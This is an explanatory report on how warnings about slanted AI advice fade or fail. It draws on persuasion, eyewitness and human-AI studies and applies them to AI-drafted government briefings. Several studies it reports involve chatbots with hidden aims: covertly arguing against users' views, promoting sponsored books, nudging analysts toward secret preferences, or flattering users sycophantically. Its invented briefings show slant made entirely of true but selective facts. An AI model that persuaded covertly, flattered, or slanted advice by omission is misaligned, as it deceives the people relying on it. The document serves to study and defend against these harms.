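Suppose some officials read a slanted case for the gas subsidy and rate their support from 0 to 100. Half of them learn straight afterwards that it was slanted. Colleagues who read nothing average 50 throughout. With invented figures, a sleeper effect would look like this:

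| Time since reading | Never learned of the slant | Learned of the slant |
|---|---|---|
| A few minutes | 60 | 51 |
| Two weeks | 57 | 53 |
| Six weeks | 55 | 55 |

The warning lowered officials' support by nine points on the first day but had no effect by week six. Half of the gap closed because the unwarned officials forgot some of the arguments and their support fell. The rest closed because the warned officials' support rose by four points, although they had read nothing new.

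Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, call a rise like this an absolute sleeper effect. The warning's benefit also shrinks in a relative sleeper effect, where the warned group's opinions may stay level or fall, but the unwarned group's fall faster.

Carl Hovland and colleagues discovered the effect among US soldiers in the Second World War. The soldiers' opinions had changed more nine weeks after they saw an army propaganda film than five days after. Hovland first suggested that people forget an untrustworthy source. But participants in later experiments could still name the source at the follow-up, so he and Walter Weiss proposed in 1951 that only the link between source and message weakens.

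*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) describes the effect as "notoriously difficult to obtain". In the paper's long series of experiments, it appeared mostly when the cue came after the message. Pratkanis and colleagues think the message and the cue act like two opposing messages, and that the later one fades faster. *The continued influence effect and situation models* instead proposes that people who know from the start that a source is unreliable build that into their picture of events, while people who find out afterwards store it as a separate memory, which can become disconnected from that picture.

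Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 datasets from 24 reports. On average, people who had received a discounting cue became more persuaded by only 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations between two measurements, which were typically a little over two weeks apart. The confidence interval ran from about 0.01 to 0.15. The rise was larger when the arguments were strong and the cue had nearly cancelled their effect at first, when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and when the cue came after the message.

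Gruder and colleagues' experiments, published in 1978, show the pattern best. Participants read a message and then a cue to discount it. The figures below are effect sizes calculated by Kumkale and Albarracín. The last column is the sum of the other two and shows roughly where each group ended up compared with people who had read nothing.

| Message or cue | Persuasion just after the cue | Later change | Sum |
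|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | | |
| Message for a four-day working week | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Message for a ban on left turns at red lights | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| **Experiment 2** | | | |
| Note that the conclusion was false | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Statement meant to provoke reactance | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Note that repeated the conclusion and called it wrong | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
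| Reactance statement and the first note | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Reactance statement and the second note | −0.02 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

The cues differed a lot in how well they worked at first, but by the follow-up every group was between 0.33 and 0.51. These figures are approximate because they assume that the opinions of people who read nothing stayed the same, and each has a margin of error of about 0.3 or 0.4. Still, they suggest that weeks later the strongest warning in the set protected people no better than the weakest.

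These experiments were unusually favourable to the effect. When Pratkanis and colleagues merely revealed after the message that its source was not credible, most of the later changes were close to zero. The typical study also had only 27 people in the group that got the cue, which is too few to detect an effect of 0.2 reliably.

Careful readers may be more at risk than careless ones. In a 1988 experiment by Mazursky and Schul, some participants thought about an advertisement's arguments and imagined using the product before they learned of a reason to doubt the advertisement. Their later rise was 0.77, compared with 0.12 for those who learned of the reason first. Thinking hard about a message helps people resist it if they already know about the slant, but otherwise it fixes the arguments in their memory.

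The official learned of the possible slant before she opened the subsidy briefing, so a sleeper effect is less likely for that briefing. If she had also read three paragraphs on gas storage in the assistant's energy review last November, the effect would be more likely for those, because the warning came months after she read them and she may have thought about them carefully at the time.

Warnings on false news stories also seem to wear off. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* found that they helped only briefly before readers' political bias returned. The paper notes that this matters in practice because people often see a story again without its label, for example when a friend sends it to them. The official likewise hears the briefing without its warning when a colleague quotes it in a meeting.

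### Reminders and habituation

If people forget a warning or lose the link between it and the message, someone can remind them. Some idea of when to do so comes from research on inoculation, which goes further than a warning by teaching people in advance how a misleading argument works and why it is wrong. According to *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, earlier work found no significant loss of protection after a week, but some researchers think a decline can show within two weeks.

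One study in the paper used a petition that falsely suggests scientists disagree about whether humans are warming the climate. Participants saw the petition immediately, ten days or thirty days after an inoculation, and some repeated the inoculation on day ten. The researchers conclude that boosters aimed at memory make people's resistance last longer. An inoculation gives people more to remember than a one-line warning does, so the official's warning may well fade sooner.

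However, repeating a warning can lead to habituation, the weakening of a response to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. Most people know this from computer security warnings, which they learn to dismiss without reading. More frequent reminders reduce forgetting but increase habituation, so the right frequency depends on which problem is worse.

People who see an AI warning every day could keep noticing and remembering it but stop caring about it, as seems to have happened with advertising labels. A banner that halves persuasion the first time it appears might reduce it much less the fiftieth time. The experiments on chatbot warnings can't show whether this happens, because they all ended after a single session.

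Suppose the official receives 200 briefings in a year, and only the three on gas storage might be slanted. If the ministry put a warning about slant on all 200, it would be irrelevant 197 times, and she would have good reason to stop reading it. A warning on only those three would reach her when she needed it and remain rare enough to notice. But the ministry can do this only if it knows which subject is affected. Sycophancy could slant almost any briefing, so there is no obvious way to make the warning rare.

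### Warnings that come after the advice

A warning about a long-used adviser usually comes after much of the advice. The closest large body of evidence on such late warnings is about eyewitnesses. In a typical experiment, people watch slides of a car accident that show a yield sign, then read an account that mentions a stop sign. Many later remember a stop sign. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, combined 25 papers in which researchers warned people about such errors just before testing their memory.

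They measured the damage as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer among people who read nothing misleading with the odds among those who did. A ratio of 1 means no damage. Without a warning the ratio was 3.40, and with one it was 1.47. Say that 80% of people who were not misled remember the right sign, which is odds of 4 to 1. Then the misled people's odds are

without a warning: 4 / 3.40 = 1.18, or 54% correct

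with a warning: 4 / 1.47 = 2.72, or 73% correct.

Blank and Launay report that warnings cut the effect to 43% of its size, since 1.47 / 3.40 = 0.43. This undersells them. Because a ratio of 1 means no damage, even a perfect warning would leave 1 / 3.40, or 29%, by the same calculation. On the logarithmic scale, where no damage is zero, warnings left

ln 1.47 / ln 3.40 = 31%

of the effect on memory for the original detail. They left 47% of the effect on how often people accepted the false one.

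Warned people also remembered unaltered details about as well as unwarned people did, so the warnings did not simply make them doubt everything.

Telling people which detail was wrong did not work reliably better than telling them that some details might be wrong. Discrediting the source, for instance by revealing that the account came from the driver in the accident, had no clear advantage either. Warnings that explained why someone had planted false details worked best, though only three papers tested them. Blank and Launay suggest that an explanation makes people more willing to search their memory, whereas a warning without one may only make them sceptical.

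These results show that a late warning can work, but not that it lasts, because the memory test came immediately after the warning. Most of the tests also came within 15 minutes of the false account. A few came a week after it and one came five weeks after, with no clear change in how well warnings worked.

Memory for events resembles opinion only in part. The witness saw the yield sign and may be able to recover that memory, but the official has no earlier opinion to go back to because she formed her first impression of gas storage from the assistant's briefings. The witness can also reject the false detail of the stop sign and keep the rest of the memory, while the official's opinion may rest on a dozen sentences she no longer remembers reading.

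The eyewitness results should therefore apply best to specific facts. If she remembers that storage would save £400 million, and had once read a lower estimate from the ministry's economists, a late warning might prompt her to look for the lower figure. It would do less to change her general sense that storage is the prudent option. After an experiment in AI-assisted shopping, researchers told participants which books the chatbot had been promoting, and few changed their decision.

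### How trust in an AI changes over weeks

If trust weakens warnings, a warning should become less effective as trust grows. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes several studies of how trust in AI develops. In a field study by Kahr and colleagues, logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time even though they recognised its imperfections. Their trust depended on the system's performance, transparency and consistency, and on their own values. In a study by other researchers, people made a long series of legal decisions with an AI, and their trust rose and fell with its accuracy, the kind of explanation it gave and the timing of its mistakes.

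A track record affects trust, as it should, but people's feelings about an AI can also change for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 Americans took part in a three-week experiment. In three groups, each person had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship, with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. A fourth group used no chatbot.

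People felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot than by the neutral one from the beginning, and the difference grew slightly. This happened even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, so an assistant that remembers its user might have a larger effect. Nothing else measured after each conversation, including people's certainty and mood, increased over the three weeks.

People normally prefer to take personal problems to friends and family rather than a chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic chatbot group than in the neutral group (d = 0.19). The difference appeared early and persisted. People in the sycophantic group were also a little less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 points compared with 5.70), though they spent as much time with them. If this continued, they might become less willing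 to consult someone who would contradict the AI.

These results only partly support the idea that an AI's influence on people grows gradually, because most of the difference between the chatbots appeared within days. A warning in the first week might already be late, and one in the tenth week might work no worse. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues did not warn anyone, but they recommend testing whether warnings about later harm would help. They doubt that users can solve the problem by choosing better assistants, because 54.6% of people in another of their experiments preferred the sycophantic chatbot after trying all three.

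### Eight weeks with a covertly slanted chatbot

The longest test so far of persuasion by trusted assistants found very little effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group spent eight weeks using a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against the user's existing view whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

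| | Shift in attitude (d) | Shift on a yes-or-no question about the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

If the three groups were about equal in size, the margin of error around the 0.034 estimate runs from roughly −0.05 to 0.12, so the covert chatbot may have had no effect. Even the top of that range is only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

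The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because it came at the end and its effect had less time to fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of an AI conversation remained after a month. At that rate, the 0.36 would fall to about 0.14, still four times the covert effect.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is a good argument about politics, since few people ask a chatbot about economic policy every day, and a chatbot that has to wait for the subject to come up gets few chances to argue. The result is also evidence against the idea that weeks of useful help make people absorb whatever political opinions the chatbot slips in.

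This applies less to advisers, because their clients raise the subject themselves. The official asked for a briefing on gas storage and will read all of it. Among the book shoppers, nearly twice as many picked a sponsored title when using a chatbot that hid its aim as when using a search engine. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin found an even larger effect in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, in which 50 specialists analysed data with an AI agent. The researchers had secretly given the agent a preference, chosen by coin flip, on each of several judgement calls. The specialists' choices matched the agent's preference 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance.

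Covert influence therefore seems to depend more on what people ask the AI to do than on how long they have used it. The shoppers and the specialists had no history with their chatbots, yet they followed them far more than the people who had used one for eight weeks did. Velez and colleagues' participants also already had an opinion on the policy, whereas the specialists faced choices where either answer was defensible. The official's decision on the subsidy is more like the specialists' choices. But the three experiments differ in so many ways that this explanation needs a direct test.

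The eight-week experiment also doesn't establish the effect of trust. Everyone in the covert group used the same chatbot for the same period, and the researchers did not randomly vary how much people trusted it. None of the three groups got the covert chatbot with a warning, so the study can't show whether a warning in week four would have made people more careful or whether they would have ignored it by week eight.

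Adding a warning to the same design would not help much, because the influence it could reduce is so small. If the warning halved an effect of 0.034, researchers would need about 54,000 people in each group to detect the reduction, or perhaps 10,000 if they could adjust very precisely for everyone's starting opinions. They would learn more by letting people use an assistant for a few months, warning half of them, and then having everyone ask it for a recommendation. If the influence were as large as it was on the shoppers, a few hundred people in each group would be enough to see whether the warning halved it.

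## What changes when AI drafts a senior decision-maker's briefings?

When AI drafts a briefing, a warning about the AI may never reach the person who makes the decision. For example, an energy official knows that an AI assistant wrote her paper on gas storage, and the security office has told her to be careful with it. Her minister gets a two-page note with her name at the bottom. The minister trusts her and has no reason to think about the assistant.

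### Who already uses AI for briefings

In April, the minister Luke Pollard confirmed in a written answer for the Ministry of Defence (2026) that British defence officials may use approved AI tools to help draft policy and legislation, as long as a person finalises and approves the text. Thomas (2026) reports in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that the ministry keeps no central record of this use and leaves individual staff to check what the AI wrote. If one of the tools turned out to be slanted, the ministry would struggle to list the affected documents.

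Civil servants in Whitehall used a tool called Redbox to summarise policy and prepare briefings, according to Digital Health's *‘Humphrey’ AI tool launched to streamline NHS and public services* (2025). The Institute for Government, a think tank, reported more than 1,000 users across two departments. According to the official record, DSIT's *Redbox*, the tool has no part in any decision-making process. That may be true of the software, but a minister who reads only a summary must base the decision on what the summary contains.

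The trade department has since turned its version into DBT Assist, which checks the papers that ask ministers for decisions. In *From Redbox to DBT Assist*, Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026) point out that when civil servants use an AI-generated summary in such a paper, "their name is on it".

American officials talk mostly about the speed of AI drafting. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, on loading all the papers for a report to Congress into an AI system and getting a draft in five hours instead of 200. By September, the Pentagon's AI platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million (Fortune, 2026). Some of the time saved is time staff would have spent reading the papers, and people who have read them are most likely to notice when a draft leaves something out.

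Intelligence agencies are also starting to use AI for drafting. In April, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written without human involvement. Ellis also expects AI "coworkers" to help analysts draft key judgments, the main conclusions of a report, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), an article in the CIA's journal, describes the core of an analyst's work as weighing rival interpretations, judging confidence and bringing out dissent. A summary can read well and contain no errors yet leave all of this out.

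Senior decision-makers also use AI to read their briefings. In a survey of 777 Norwegian board members, three out of four used AI in some form for board work, and some had it summarise their board papers, according to NHH's *AI is in Norwegian boardrooms*. If managers also draft those papers with AI, two systems filter the information before it reaches the director, one in drafting the paper and the other in summarising it.

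Irish civil servants can use certain AI tools but may not use them to generate answers to members of parliament or the media (Hosford, 2026, *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*). In November, Downing Street admitted that an aide had asked ChatGPT for feedback on a draft prime ministerial speech, but insisted that nobody had used the suggestions (EconoTimes, *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*).

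People who use AI for official text rarely mention it. Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* (2026) describes running a detector over about 4,200 motions in the UK Parliament. The detector flagged 243 as AI-assisted, and none disclosed using AI. The flagged share rose from 3.5% in 2022 to 15% in 2026. The 2022 figure looks too high because ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November, so many of those motions were probably false alarms. But even if the detector wrongly flags 3.5% of human-written motions every year, about 12% of the 2026 motions contained AI text. Outsiders can't run a detector over confidential briefings, so the share for briefings could be much higher or lower.

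### One set of facts, two briefings

A slanted briefing need not take a position. Say the energy ministry has the following facts about gas storage, all invented:

- The subsidy would cost £60 million a year.
- Gas ran short in two of the past 20 winters. The extra storage would have saved about £400 million in each of those and £20 million in each of the others.
- Of 500 consultation responses, 300 supported the subsidy, and 240 of those came from companies that would gain from it.
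- Paying factories to use less gas in severe winters would cost £15 million a year and save about £200 million in each severe winter.

Here are two ways to brief them.

| | Briefing A | Briefing B |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Gas ran short in two of the past 20 winters. | Gas supplies were sufficient in 18 of the past 20 winters. |
| Money | For £60 million a year, storage would save £400 million in a severe winter. | Storage would cost £60 million a year and save £20 million in a normal winter. |
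| Consultation | 300 of 500 responses supported the subsidy. | 240 of the 300 supportive responses came from companies that would gain. |
| Options | Subsidise storage, or do nothing. | Pay factories to use less gas, subsidise storage, or do nothing. |

Every sentence in both briefings is true. With all the facts, the official could work out the average yearly result of each policy in millions of pounds:

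storage: 0.1 × 400 + 0.9 × 20 − 60 = −2

factories: 0.1 × 200 − 15 = 5.

The subsidy roughly breaks even, and paying the factories looks slightly better. Neither briefing contains the numbers needed to calculate either result. A reader of Briefing A would probably choose the subsidy, and a reader of Briefing B would probably reject it.

If the reader of Briefing A is warned that it may favour the subsidy, she can check each sentence and will find nothing wrong. To resist, she has to think of the 18 winters the briefing leaves out, or of a policy it doesn't list. This is harder than arguing against a claim, and it requires the knowledge of the subject that she wanted the briefing to provide.

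People are bad at noticing what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with diagrams of the reasons why a car might not start. People who saw the full diagram put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". With several of the main causes removed from the diagram, that figure should have been about 47%, but people put it at only about 14%. Car mechanics also underestimated what was missing.

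False statements are easier to catch than omitted options, because anyone can look up a reference and find that it doesn't exist, but there is no such test for an omission. iAfrica reports that South Africa withdrew a draft national AI policy after it turned out to contain fictitious references. The responsible minister thought that someone had probably included AI-generated citations without checking them.

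AI also selects ideas while people write with it. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who wrote with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with. But the assistant had filtered the ideas, so they could judge only the ones it showed them. An official's deputy could truthfully say they agreed with every line of a draft and still have passed on the assistant's slant.

If the deputy pastes two paragraphs from the assistant into a note, their slant appears to come from a person. The official reads them as a colleague's work, and the minister reads them as the official's. Neither would think of a warning about the assistant while reading. An intent disclosure, which halved a political chatbot's influence, would help here only if it stayed with the text, and someone would still have to know that the assistant had an aim.

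### Writing with a biased assistant

People who draft briefings with AI may come to believe what they drafted. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an AI assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue either for or against social media.

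People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in a given sentence that it is good for society. The assistant that opposed social media had a similar effect in the other direction. On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

Afterwards, the writers answered a survey without the assistant. Among those whose assistant had favoured social media, 45% said it is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The effect sizes for opinions were 0.22 with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. These are small, but they came from about six minutes of writing. The effect on the posts themselves was larger, at about 0.5. Haste explains some of this larger effect, which fell to 0.34 among people who spent four to six minutes on their post.

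Few participants noticed the assistant's slant. Its suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10% of those who already agreed with it and 30% of those who disagreed. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. A deputy who already supports storage would therefore be poorly placed to notice that an assistant's suggestions lean the same way.

Jakesch and colleagues did not warn their participants. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a later study of 2,582 people in which Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others did give warnings. In the first of its two experiments, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. An assistant whose suggestions favoured such tests moved opinions by almost half a point on a five-point scale. Even the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggestions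 shifted in the same direction. Another group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing alone, and their opinions moved less.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance and then had each of them write about one of four subjects, including fracking and the death penalty. They told some people before the task that the suggestions were biased, and told others straight afterwards. Neither the warning nor the debriefing reduced the shift in people's opinions.

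This is the most discouraging result so far for forewarning, and it surprised the researchers, who had expected the warning to help. But the experiment could have missed a warning that removed a fifth of the shift, because each group had roughly 275 people if the control group and the three groups with an assistant were about equal in size. The warning may also have been mild, since Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. All the participants were ordinary people online, writing short essays with no consequences.

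Still, there is a good reason why a warning might fail here even though it works against a chatbot that argues openly. Williams-Ceci suggests three ways writing could change a person's mind. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or find the assistant's side easier to remember because they have just been working on it. In all three, their own text persuades them, and a warning about the assistant gives them no reason to distrust that text.

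The official reads her briefings but does not write them, so her position is closer to that of the people who read a list of arguments. The risk is larger for whoever on her staff drafts with the assistant. If she asks the deputy whether the case for the subsidy holds up, she may get a sincere yes from someone whose opinion the same assistant has shifted, which makes this human check less independent than it appears.

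### Evidence from officials, and from people who feel powerful

Almost all the evidence about warnings comes from students and paid online participants. Senior decision-makers could be more resistant to persuasion because they have more experience of others trying to influence them, or less resistant because they have less time.

In 2023, the public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands, including the largest on officials, with 1,345 civil servants. Participants had to make a decision using a prediction and other evidence that pointed the other way. They followed the prediction no more often when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. They may still have trusted both sources too much or too little.

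In the second experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about an ethnic group, but the civil servants did not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think this is because the civil servants took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. If so, the scandal may have made officials alert to one specific bias, which a one-line notice rarely does. But the researchers did not randomly decide who had heard of the scandal, and civil servants may differ from the public in other ways.

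Dutch police officers showed a different weakness in a 2023 experiment by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen. They followed an AI system's recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement, and explaining the recommendations did not increase their trust. Officers like these would catch an AI that contradicts them for bad reasons, but would have little protection against a sycophantic one.

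In a 2024 study of national security decisions, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI. The participants were members of the public, not military officers. Those with the least experience of AI slightly distrusted it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Senior officials who use an AI assistant every day without knowing how it works might belong in the middle group, though the experiment can't confirm that.

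Against all this, power seems to make people listen less. In most experiments on advice, people make an estimate, hear an adviser's figure and then give a final answer. If the official first guesses that storage would save £100 million, hears £400 million and settles on £190 million, she has given the advice a weight of

(190 − 100) / (400 − 100) = 0.3.

People with more power gave advice less weight in four studies by See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), largely because they were more confident in their own judgement. One study surveyed working professionals and had their co-workers rate how well they took advice. In the last study, people who had been made to feel powerful were also less accurate. Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012) found that people who felt powerful discounted experts as heavily as novices, whereas others gave experts more weight than novices. The difference shrank when the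 powerful people felt they were cooperating with their advisers.

A slanted briefing can still mislead a minister who discounts advice. These experiments measure how far people move from an estimate they already have, and a briefing often supplies the first estimate. A confident minister might overrule the recommendation in Briefing A and choose to do nothing, without ever learning about the factories. Such a minister also discounts good advice, and may not listen to a warning from the security office.

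The real decision-makers in these studies were Dutch civil servants and police officers, and the professionals in See and colleagues' survey. None were ministers, generals or chief executives, and none had spent a year working with the adviser they were judging.

### Recording a view first

If a warning is hard to remember and apply, a ministry could instead change the order in which people read and decide. The simplest change is to have the decision-maker write down her view before opening the briefing.

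Fogliato and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for abnormalities in X-rays with the help of an AI tool. When the radiologists had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's, they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the tool less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They seem to have defended the answers they had committed to. Recording an answer first took no extra time, so the main drawback was that they rejected more good advice.

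People who answer a question before seeing an AI's answer often still change theirs when the AI disagrees. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. The experiment does not show how often they would have followed the AI without answering first, so we can't tell whether answering first reduced its influence.

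Mor Naaman, one of Williams-Ceci's co-authors, uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts, because then, he told Science News, "at least I know that the seed [of the idea] is mine." The habit is sensible, but someone who follows it could still drop their own idea in favor of a better-written AI draft.

A further problem is that the official has no view on gas storage to record. She could write down questions instead: what does this cost in an ordinary year, who gains, and what else could the money buy? She would then notice that Briefing A has no proper answer to any of them. Questions also give her less to defend than a conclusion does, so they might avoid some of the drawback that Fogliato and colleagues found, but this is an untested guess.

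### Prompts at the moment of decision

Williams-Ceci wonders whether people need a reminder beside the biased suggestion while they do the task. The closest test is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in which 199 people used an AI to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some simply saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation. Others had to wait for the suggestion, ask for it, or make their own choice first.

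These small obstacles made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, though they still followed it too often. The better a design worked, the less people liked it, so a software company that wants satisfied customers has good reason to remove the obstacles. The obstacles also helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than people who don't, and even an official who usually enjoys it may not when she is under pressure late in the day.

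The content of a prompt also matters. "Are you sure?" would not help the reader of Briefing A, because she is already sure. "Name an option that this paper does not mention" might help, but she would have to answer it 200 times a year, and by the spring she would probably have a stock answer.

### A second adviser

Comparing two briefings can reveal what one of them leaves out. A reader with both Briefing A and Briefing B would have all the figures for the storage sum and know that the factory option exists.

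In a 2024 study by Lu, Wang and Yin, people who always saw a second opinion next to an AI's recommendation followed bad recommendations less often, but also rejected more good ones. The results were the same whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI. When people could choose when to ask for one, they sometimes followed fewer bad recommendations without rejecting more good ones. This suggests that the official should ask for a second briefing only when something bothers her or the stakes are high.

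The second adviser has to be independent of the first. Suppose each of two assistants leaves out the factory option 20% of the time. If they are independent, both leave it out in

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

of cases. If they learned from similar material, and the second leaves it out 70% of the time when the first does, the figure is

0.2 × 0.7 = 14%,

and the second briefing has removed less than a third of the risk. A human economist who has not read the first briefing would be more independent but would take days. The trade department's checking tool offers a cheaper compromise. One policy adviser told Dennen and Chernbumroong that it acts as "an independent pair of eyes" on the argument and evidence in a submission. It probably does catch weak arguments, but praise from a user isn't evidence that it would catch a missing option, particularly in a draft by a similar model.

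She could also ask one assistant to make the best case for the subsidy and another the best case against it. Open advocacy gives her something to argue with, which a neutral-looking summary doesn't. But she has to read twice as much, and she may give the two cases equal weight when one is much weaker.

### Marking what a draft left out

The most direct remedy for selection is to end every briefing with a list of the options, figures and objections the drafter considered and dropped. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a list protects readers of AI-drafted briefings. The experiments with car failures suggest it would have some effect, since people paid far more attention to causes they were shown.

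They also suggest a drawback. When Fischhoff and colleagues split one cause into two, people thought it more important. A list of six trivial omissions could therefore make a sound briefing look worse than it is and lead the minister to reject it. The list could also miss the omission that matters, because an assistant slanted towards storage may leave the factories out of both the briefing and the list.

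The ministry can partly avoid this by fixing the headings in advance. If every subsidy paper must give the cost in an ordinary year, the share of supporters who stand to gain, and the cheapest alternative, a missing item is easy to notice, and the assistant has less freedom to choose what to include. But fixed headings fit some decisions badly, and the staff who design them bring their own views about what matters.

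None of the four measures depends on the official remembering the warning, but they all take time. If a written list of questions takes five minutes and a second briefing takes half an hour to obtain and compare, doing both for all 200 briefings would take her about 117 hours a year, or three working weeks. Doing both for only the ten largest decisions would take under six hours. That would catch an operator who slants only the briefings on major decisions, but it would miss a sycophantic assistant that agrees with her a little too readily in the other 190.
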